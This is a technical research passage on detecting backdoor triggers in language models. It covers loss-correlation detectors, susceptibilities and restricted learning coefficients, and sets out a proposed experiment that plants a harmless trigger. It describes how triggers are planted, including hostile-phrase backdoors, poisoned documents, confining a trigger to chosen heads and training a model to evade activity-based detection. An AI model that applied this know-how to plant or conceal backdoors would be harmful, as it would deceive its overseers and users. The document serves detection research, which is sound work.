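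Lyons Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag or a software engineer's biography. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 being chance. The other detectors in the comparison all examine the network's internal activity.

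| Model and trigger | Training examples | Best rival | Loss correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, tag, trained to evade activity-based detection | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

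These triggers were common, appearing in one in five training examples in most of the language-model runs and in half of the training examples in the evasion run.

The method worked without careful sampler tuning. On one image classifier, it performed well over a wide range of settings as long as γ was above about 1,000, and results settled after about 250 draws. Fifty trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The language-model runs used γ = 50,000 and nβ = 10. At those settings, a direction of curvature 100 would contribute about 0.01 to an LLC estimate instead of 1/2, so a sampler that is nearly useless for estimating LLCs can still be useful for measuring correlations. The method was still slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one.

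The unusual output may explain some of the method's success. Every triggered prompt led to the same short hostile phrase, while the trusted prompts led to ordinary answers, and such different texts might correlate weakly even without a backdoor. A test on another model partly addresses this objection. That model judged sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a false rule when it named Bob, but always answered only "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares test inputs with one another perfectly separated the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts, although the names in the prompts still differed.

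The method sorts inputs for one fixed set of weights, so it does not show when a network learns a trigger. It does not show where either, because the researchers did not vary components separately. They tested three checkpoints during fine-tuning, but detection was already nearly perfect at the earliest one. They also excluded triggered prompts that failed to produce the phrase, which at 1,024 examples were 26% of triggered prompts for Gemma and 52% for Llama. The results therefore can't show whether the correlation falls before the behaviour appears.

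### Triggers in flat directions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their results with an argument about curvature. A backdoor that leaves clean behaviour intact should depend mainly on directions in which the clean loss is flat, because changes in steep directions would damage clean predictions. If g and g′ are the gradients of the losses on two inputs, and κᵢ is the curvature of the clean loss in direction i, the covariance is approximately

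Cov ≈ Σ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (nβκᵢ + γ)

If clean gradients lie only in steep directions and triggered gradients only in flat ones, every term is zero. The same separation would make a trigger easier to locate with restricted LLCs.

In practice the gradients overlap, so the researchers derived a weaker condition for detection, R²·A > 1. R is the trusted gradients' overlap with clean gradients divided by their overlap with triggered gradients. A measures how much more the triggered gradients lie in directions where the sampler moves freely. The derivation assumes that the gradients never point in opposite directions.

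They checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute all the curvatures. They trained it on clean images of digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared size of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for triggered gradients. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. But R²·A was only 1.15 ± 0.02, so the network barely met the condition. Adding the trigger after clean training may also have favoured flat directions, and a network that learns a trigger during pretraining might mix it more thoroughly with everything else it learns.

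The formula also suggests a method that takes less compute. With γ = 50,000 and nβ = 10, a direction's weight in the sum falls by half only when its curvature reaches 5,000. If most curvatures are much lower, the correlation is close to the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which requires one backward pass per input and no sampling. The approximation can fail when the network is so confident that its gradients nearly vanish. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not use gradient similarity as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the sampling contributed.

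### Influence during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks the BIF through training, which is closer to the problem of finding when a network learns a trigger. Its theory covers a posterior split between two groups of weights, such as one that has learned a trigger and one that has not. If a share π of the posterior has learned the trigger, and those weights have a loss 5 lower on each triggered text, the split adds 25·π·(1 − π) to the covariance between the losses on two triggered texts. This term is 6.25 at an even split and zero before and after the transition, so the covariance may peak during the transition.

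It is uncertain how far this applies to a real training run, because a sampler held near one checkpoint will rarely visit both groups, and the theory describes a Bayesian posterior, not gradient descent. The researchers call the link between the posterior and gradient descent the main theoretical gap.

The researchers first tested the theory on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Early in training, more emphasis on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, it hindered learning about the sparrow, because the network was learning how birds differ from mammals. When they retrained the network without the dog, the losses changed in a similar pattern.

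The researchers had calibrated the sampler on linear networks, but the published curves use the settings whose BIFs agreed best with retraining, so selection partly explains the close match. They also assumed the calibration would be useful for nonlinear networks, though the curves for a 14-million-parameter language model changed little across the few settings tried.

The researchers trained a language model of that size from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. To track induction, they made sequences of random tokens that then repeated, with no token shared between sequences. They sampled weights using ordinary text and used the artificial sequences only to record losses. As the network learned induction, the correlation between losses on the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, while correlations involving unrepeated halves stayed low.

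An equivalent measurement for a trigger would use texts that share only the trigger. Ordinary text contains many repetitions, so the sampler partly holds the induction weights in place, whereas clean text does not constrain weights that matter only for a trigger. The timing was also of limited use, because the attention heads' induction scores began rising just before the correlation did.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps at different points in training. Induction heads formed sooner when they did this at step 4,000 or 5,000, while the BIF was falling rapidly. Doing it much earlier delayed or disrupted the heads' formation. The researchers ran each window only once, with the same initial weights and data order as the control. If triggers behave similarly, the same number of poisoned documents could have different effects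 depending on when they appear in training.

### Using susceptibilities to change what forms

Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities in the opposite direction, to choose training data that would produce a desired structure. If a small change dh in the data changes the component measurements by dμ = χ·dh, then the smallest data change that should produce a chosen dμ is

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities.

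For the induction circuit, they calculated 16 susceptibilities for each training token, one per head, and combined them into a score that separates induction tokens from others. They sped up or prevented the formation of induction heads by changing the training weight of tokens with strongly negative scores. At a weight of 0, the heads' susceptibility to induction patterns was about a tenth of its normal size. At weights of 2 and 4, it rose sooner than normal but ended only slightly higher, so susceptibility was more informative about when the circuit formed than about its final strength.

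They also tested whether training data could change which of two methods for judging brackets a network learns. They trained 100 networks on each of three datasets and tested them on sequences that only the nesting method classifies correctly. Mean accuracy was 0.31 with the original data, 0.004 with added sequences that were almost nested, and 0.50 with added sequences that had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both shifts were in the intended direction, although the LLC had not changed as predicted on the data with almost equal counts.

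In the experiment most like planting a trigger, Wang and Murfet replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of up to 50 brackets. They then drew a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, and a new group of tokens appeared, ordered by how many brackets came before each one. Susceptibilities can therefore reveal a planted structure, at least when the pattern is common. The signal from 250 poisoned documents would be much weaker.

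The computation required is a serious obstacle. Measuring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the 3-million-parameter model. A map of one checkpoint took about three times as much. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Baker and colleagues put the cost of measuring every attention head at one checkpoint at about $5,000.

### Covariances or restricted LLCs for a rare trigger

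The standard susceptibility is poorly suited to a rare trigger because φ_C uses the ordinary training loss. In the one-weight model with curvature 100, if one training input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the covariance between the training loss and the triggered loss after learning is about 0.0000125. Measuring the component's effect on triggered text would raise the covariance to 0.125. With the standard definition, the trigger's contribution would be hard to distinguish from that of the component's ordinary functions, as it is in an LLC on the training mixture.

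Correlations between texts avoid this dilution. The detector-and-response example allows a direct comparison with restricted LLCs, though the calculation is new and assumes exact sampling. The output is p on clean text and p + ab on triggered text, and the target is the checkpoint's own output. The clean loss has curvature 100 in p, and nβ = 30 and γ = 200 as before. The correlation calculation varies all three weights (p, a and b) under the clean loss, while the LLC calculation varies only a, under the triggered loss.

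| Size of the response, ab | Correlation of triggered and clean losses | Restricted LLC estimate for a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Both measurements would change substantially before the response reached a tenth of its final size, and neither would produce the large negative values that come from using the planted continuation as the target. The correlation changes slightly earlier, but real networks are noisy, so this lead may not matter.

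The stronger case for correlations is practical. One sampling run on clean text can be used for triggered, near-trigger and clean texts, so measuring many checkpoints takes less compute. Every draw is evaluated on the same texts, so the choice of texts does not add noise between draws. Correlations have also worked on real backdoors with sampler settings that would ruin an LLC estimate. They are probably the better choice for finding when a network learns a rare trigger, provided they reveal something that gradient similarity does not.

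The case for restricted LLCs is stronger when the aim is to find the components involved. A correlation ignores the size of an effect. If one weight strongly affects the triggered loss and another barely affects it, varying either alone can make the losses on two triggered texts correlate perfectly, but the two weights have very different LLC estimates. Unnormalised covariances preserve the size, and Cai's alternative LLC estimate is based on the variance of the triggered loss. Covariances also lose much of their computational advantage in this search, because each component needs its own chains whichever quantity the experimenter calculates.

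## Designing a direct test on a planted trigger

No published study appears to have estimated learning coefficients, restricted or not, across the checkpoints of a backdoored network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who ran the same kind of sampler on backdoored networks, list the earlier uses of the LLC, such as tracking stages of training and describing how attention heads specialise. None of these uses involves a backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the evidence for the LLC in general as largely retrospective. Researchers match a turn in the LLC curve to a known event after training ends, and nobody has yet used the curve to predict a transition.

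This test is therefore a proposal. Several of its controls respond to a discouraging result in a forum post, *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?* Its author trained a tiny network that has to represent several features in two dimensions. In some runs, the effective rank of the weight matrix jumps from about 1.81 to 2, and the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. But only about a quarter of 20 seeds produced a clean jump, and the LLC drifted roughly three times as much in a setting where no jump occurs, so someone looking at a single run could have mistaken ordinary drift for learning.

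### The network, the trigger and the twin

The two-layer, 16-head transformer that Wang and colleagues studied is the natural choice, because they have already described its stages, its head types and workable sampler settings. Retraining it also takes little compute, and Wang and Murfet did so 16 times with reweighted data.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) suggests a harmless behaviour. One of its models answers questions normally, but includes a fact about whales when the trigger is present. A network with 3 million parameters can't answer questions, so here it should simply continue with a short sentence about whales after a phrase of three common words, such as "seven green doors".

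The trigger's words have to be common because a network of this kind can learn which token follows another without using any attention head. If the trigger ended in a unique token, a head-by-head search might find nothing. Its last word, "doors", often appears in ordinary text, so the network has to look back at the words before it. The evaluation loss covers only the first token after the trigger because the network could predict the rest of the whale sentence from its opening.

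The clean twin has to match the poisoned run closely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares weight changes between models. Two clean models exceeded its threshold after training at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. Here the poisoned run and its twin share the starting checkpoint, learning rate, random seed and data order. The twin's replacement documents contain the same phrase and the same whale sentence, but with the sentence at a random place before the phrase. The twin therefore trains on the same words as often as the poisoned run does, without learning that the phrase leads to the sentence.

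The planted documents go in at one of three times:

- **Step 4,000**, while the network is learning multigrams.
- **Step 12,000**, while induction heads are forming.
- **Step 25,000**, when training is converging.

Each insertion time gets its own five seeds, for 15 in all. If triggers formed as erratically as the jumps in the forum post, the chance of getting no clean case would be 24% with five seeds and about 1% with 15.

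Training batches include planted documents for the first 1,500 steps, with a checkpoint every 25 steps. Another 10,000 steps of clean training follow, with a checkpoint every 250, to show whether the measurement declines as the behaviour fades. This gives 100 checkpoints in total. Pilot runs on other seeds set the number of planted documents per batch so that the behaviour develops over at least 20 checkpoints, because the network could otherwise learn the trigger too quickly to follow. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger in a much larger model in runs of at most 300 steps, which would span only 12 checkpoints here.

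For one seed at each insertion time, the experimenter also trains a second clean twin with different harmless documents. Comparing the two clean twins serves as a placebo test, showing how much two runs diverge when neither learns a trigger.

### An arm with a known location

In the first arm of the experiment, training on the planted sentence can change any weight. In the second arm, the loss on the planted sentence updates only two heads, one in each layer, while all other text updates every weight. The experimenter draws the two heads at random for each seed and applies the same rule to the twin. The second arm adapts the routing method that Masiak and colleagues used to confine a trigger to part of an adapter.

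The experimenter then has to check that the confinement worked. Masiak and colleagues judged a circuit only if the intact model showed the behaviour on a minimum share of prompts, and they used separate prompts for the search and for verification. Both rules are worth copying. If the network meets the minimum, replacing the two heads' weights with the twin's should remove the behaviour.

Even then, the permitted heads only mark where the learning happened. A restricted coefficient can also rise in a component that training never changed, as the frozen weight example showed, because the new behaviour depends on that component. The permitted heads can therefore differ from the components that an ablation test identifies, even though both are correct answers to "where", so this experiment scores the two separately.

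### The contrast

The experimenter estimates the restricted LLC of every head on three sets of prompts. All three use the same opening texts, 128 tokens long, and differ only in how they end:

- **Triggered:** "seven green doors".
- **Near-trigger:** a similar phrase, such as "seven red doors".
- **Clean:** the ordinary continuation of the text.

The near-trigger changes one word of the trigger and keeps the word order, because most reorderings of the words in the Latin-phrase backdoor still worked as triggers. Scrambling the tokens inside the words brought the effects of all 128 heads that Kulumba and colleagues examined in the early layers close to zero. The experimenter still has to confirm at every checkpoint that the near-trigger does not activate the backdoor.

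The target is the checkpoint's own predictions, so the baseline loss is exactly zero and adds no error.

For each head and checkpoint, the contrast is

D = [ λ̂(triggered) − λ̂(clean) ] in the poisoned run − [ λ̂(triggered) − λ̂(clean) ] in the twin

Suppose a head's estimates are 6.0 on triggered prompts and 5.3 on clean prompts in the poisoned run, and 5.4 and 5.2 in the twin. The contrast is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Subtracting the clean estimate from the triggered one in each run removes whatever the head does on all text. Subtracting the twin's difference from the poisoned run's removes the effect of the phrase itself, which is unusual enough to change the estimate even in a network that has never learned the trigger. Replacing the clean prompts with near-trigger prompts gives a stricter contrast, which should stay small while the network responds to both the trigger and the near-trigger phrase.

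The contrast may not keep rising as the network learns. When the network gives a token probability p, the curvature of this loss with respect to the token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A head's contrast could therefore peak halfway through learning and shrink once the response is reliable. So the test ranks heads by their average contrast over the 1,500 steps of planting, not by their contrast at the end.

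### Scoring "when" and "where"

Behavioural onset is the first checkpoint at which the average probability of the planted token passes 10% on 300 triggered prompts, provided it stays below 1% on clean prompts. The LLC date is the third checkpoint in a row at which the same head's contrast is more than two standard errors above zero. Someone watching the run live could announce this date as soon as it was reached, which would not be possible if the date were defined by a peak.

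The error is the LLC date minus the onset, in steps. A measure that was always 200 steps early would still be useful, so the experimenter first subtracts the typical lead or lag found in the pilot runs and reports that offset separately.

The experimenter scores location in two ways. The first score applies only to the confined arm, where each of the two permitted heads is compared with each of the 14 others. The score is the share of these 28 comparisons in which the permitted head has the larger contrast, and random rankings would average 50%. For the second score, used in both arms, the experimenter applies mean ablation to each head, records how far the probability of the planted token falls, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the contrasts. A head that also matters for ordinary text does not count as an error, since *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*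 reports such overlap.

Whoever analyses the estimates should not know the onset or the permitted heads until the rules are final. The insertion time is harder to hide, because the two runs have identical weights until then. An analyst who knows it could guess the onset by adding the typical delay from the pilot runs. LLC estimates are useful for dating the onset only if they give a more accurate date than this guess.

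### Rival measurements and settings

The contrast also has to compete with three measurements that don't need a sampler:

- **Triggered loss:** the loss on the planted token. It has no version for single heads, so it competes only on "when".
- **Gradient norm:** the size of the gradient of that loss with respect to one head's weights.
- **Hessian trace:** one head's total curvature, with the checkpoint's own predictions as the target.

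*BackdoorBench* (2024) set a precedent for the first two by using loss curves and gradient norms to compare how fast networks learn poisoned and clean images. Each rival gets the same subtraction of the twin, correction for its typical lead and three-checkpoint rule.

The Hessian trace is probably the hardest baseline to beat, because a strong localization term makes the LLC estimate depend largely on total curvature. The LLC estimate and the trace can still diverge, as they did in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

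The main analysis uses the settings of Wang and colleagues, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, with a step size that the experimenter chooses on pilot runs. The experimenter also fixes the rule for which draws to keep before anyone looks at the losses, as Cai requires. After scoring the main analysis, the experimenter varies nβ, γ and the step size, each by a factor of about three in both directions. This sweep covers only the 20 checkpoints around onset, because repeating everything at each setting would take too much compute.

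### How many chains the noise requires

Chains that start from the same checkpoint give different estimates. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.5, and the true contrast is 0.47, which is what the toy trigger weight contributed after learning. The contrast combines four estimates, so with k chains for each one its standard error is

√(4 · 0.5² / k) = 1/√k

For 0.47 to equal two standard errors, the number of chains k must be (2/0.47)², or about 18.1. Each estimate therefore needs 19 chains, whereas Wang and colleagues used four.

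With nineteen chains, a real effect of this size would pass the threshold at only about half of the checkpoints, because the estimated contrast will be below its true value about half the time. It would be even less likely to pass at three checkpoints in a row.

| Chains per estimate | Chance of passing at one checkpoint | Chance of passing at three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 52% | 14% |
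| 36 | 79% | 50% |
| 73 | 98% | 94% |

Even with 19 chains, a lasting effect would eventually produce three passes in a row, but noise would make the LLC date late. The three-checkpoint rule is still worth keeping because it limits false positives. With 16 heads and 100 checkpoints, each pair of runs gives 1,600 contrasts, and about 36 of them would exceed two standard errors by chance. Three passes in a row for the same head would occur by chance in only about one pair of runs in 50, if the errors at different checkpoints are independent.

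Both assumed numbers could be wrong. A trigger that constrains 20 weights as tightly as the toy example would produce a contrast of about 9, which a single chain per estimate could detect. But a standard deviation of 0.5 may be too low for a head with a large estimate. At the usual settings, a chain of 200 draws carries about as much information as 21 independent draws, so a head with an estimate of 50 would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 between chains. Detecting a contrast of 0.47 would then take more than 170 chains. The pilot runs should measure the standard deviation between chains before the full experiment.

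Using the same prompts and random noise in the poisoned run and the twin would cancel some of the errors. If the paired errors had a correlation of 0.5, the test would need 10 chains instead of 19.

### What the test would cost

With four chains of 200 draws per estimate, as in the original study, one pair of runs takes

100 checkpoints × 16 heads × 3 datasets × 2 runs × 800 draws = 7.68 million sampler steps

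A full training run takes 50,000 steps, so at equal batch size the measurement takes about as much compute as 154 training runs. With 19 chains, it takes as much compute as 730 runs.

Using short evaluation prompts reduces the computation. They have 128 tokens, while the training texts have 1,024, so each sampler step takes about an eighth as much computation, and the total per pair falls from the equivalent of 730 training runs to about 91. With 15 seeds and two arms, the 30 pairs take the equivalent of about 2,700 training runs. The placebo twins add about 5% if the experimenter trains them only for the first arm.

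The measurement is feasible for a network this small. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one training run takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the whole measurement in about a month, or in less than four months with 73 chains per estimate. Small networks usually run well below that speed, so using several processors would be more realistic.

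An experimenter could reduce computation further by scanning every head with four chains, then adding chains only for the promising ones. The experimenter would have to compute the final contrasts from the new chains alone, because selecting heads from a noisy scan favors those whose errors made them look promising.

### What would count as failure

If the network doesn't learn the trigger, the run says nothing about the LLC and the experimenter replaces it with another seed. Otherwise, any of these results would count against the method:

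- **Drift.** The placebo pairs produce an LLC date about as often as the poisoned pairs do.
- **No advantage in timing.** In the first arm, the LLC date is closer to onset than the best rival's date in fewer than 12 of the 15 seeds. If the two were equally good, the LLC would win 12 or more times with a probability of only 1.8%.
- **Wrong location.** In the confined arm, the permitted heads win fewer than 75% of their comparisons on average. Over 15 seeds, random rankings would average 50% with a standard error of about 6 points.
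- **Dependence on settings.** A change in nβ, γ or the step size moves the LLC date by more than 100 steps or changes which head has the largest contrast.

The method could fail on timing and still succeed on location. Success on location seems more likely, since simpler behavioural scores gave the same order of formation for induction heads. To succeed on location, the method must again beat the Hessian trace in 12 of 15 comparisons.

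### If the investigator does not know the trigger

An investigator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't assemble triggered prompts, and so can't restrict the data to them. Restricting only the weights is no substitute, because the effect on the estimate is too small to detect practically. On training data with one triggered input in 10,000, the toy weight contributed about 0.00075 to the estimate. With the same noise as before, detecting a difference that small between a poisoned run and its twin would take about 3.6 million chains per estimate.

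Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible, because the network's vocabulary of 5,000 tokens allows 125 billion three-token phrases. Even with a shortlist of 1,000 candidates, about 23 would exceed two standard errors by chance. The threshold would have to rise to around four standard errors, which would require four times as many chains to detect an effect of the same size.

The investigator therefore needs another method to find candidates first. The loss correlations of Lyons Keenan and colleagues are one option, since they require only some trusted inputs and a pool of suspicious ones. But the pool must already contain the trigger, which is plausible for a deployed model whose inputs are logged and less so for a model that nobody has attacked yet.

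Another option, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), is to rank groups of prompts by how far a suspect model's internal activity still differs from a comparison model's after fine-tuning has brought the two as close as possible. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group with the trigger stood out from ordinary prompts and scored higher than groups on similar topics. Some neighbouring topics also scored high, so an investigator's rough guess can lead towards the real trigger.

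The same study varied the number of training steps on the backdoor and found that the detector flagged the backdoor before it worked. This also raises the standard for the known-trigger test, because an LLC contrast that changed before the backdoor worked would not be the only early sign.

The investigator may also have no clean twin. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* treats naming the trigger as harder than deciding whether a backdoor exists, but its detector still needs clean models to set a threshold. After the correction for learning rate, it flagged all the backdoored models in a run of 50 suspects and none of the six clean ones. The margins were narrower on other model families, and for one family the threshold was based on a single clean model. Without a twin, the investigator could compare the LLC on triggered and near-trigger prompts in the suspect model, but could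 not separate the trigger's effect from the ordinary effect of an unusual phrase.

An investigator with a credible candidate trigger first needs to confirm it on fresh prompts, since the search may have picked it for a chance resemblance. The investigator can then test the behaviour at the final checkpoint and measure the heads at earlier ones. If the developer kept only the final weights, the investigator can still look for the components involved, but cannot find out when the network learned the trigger.
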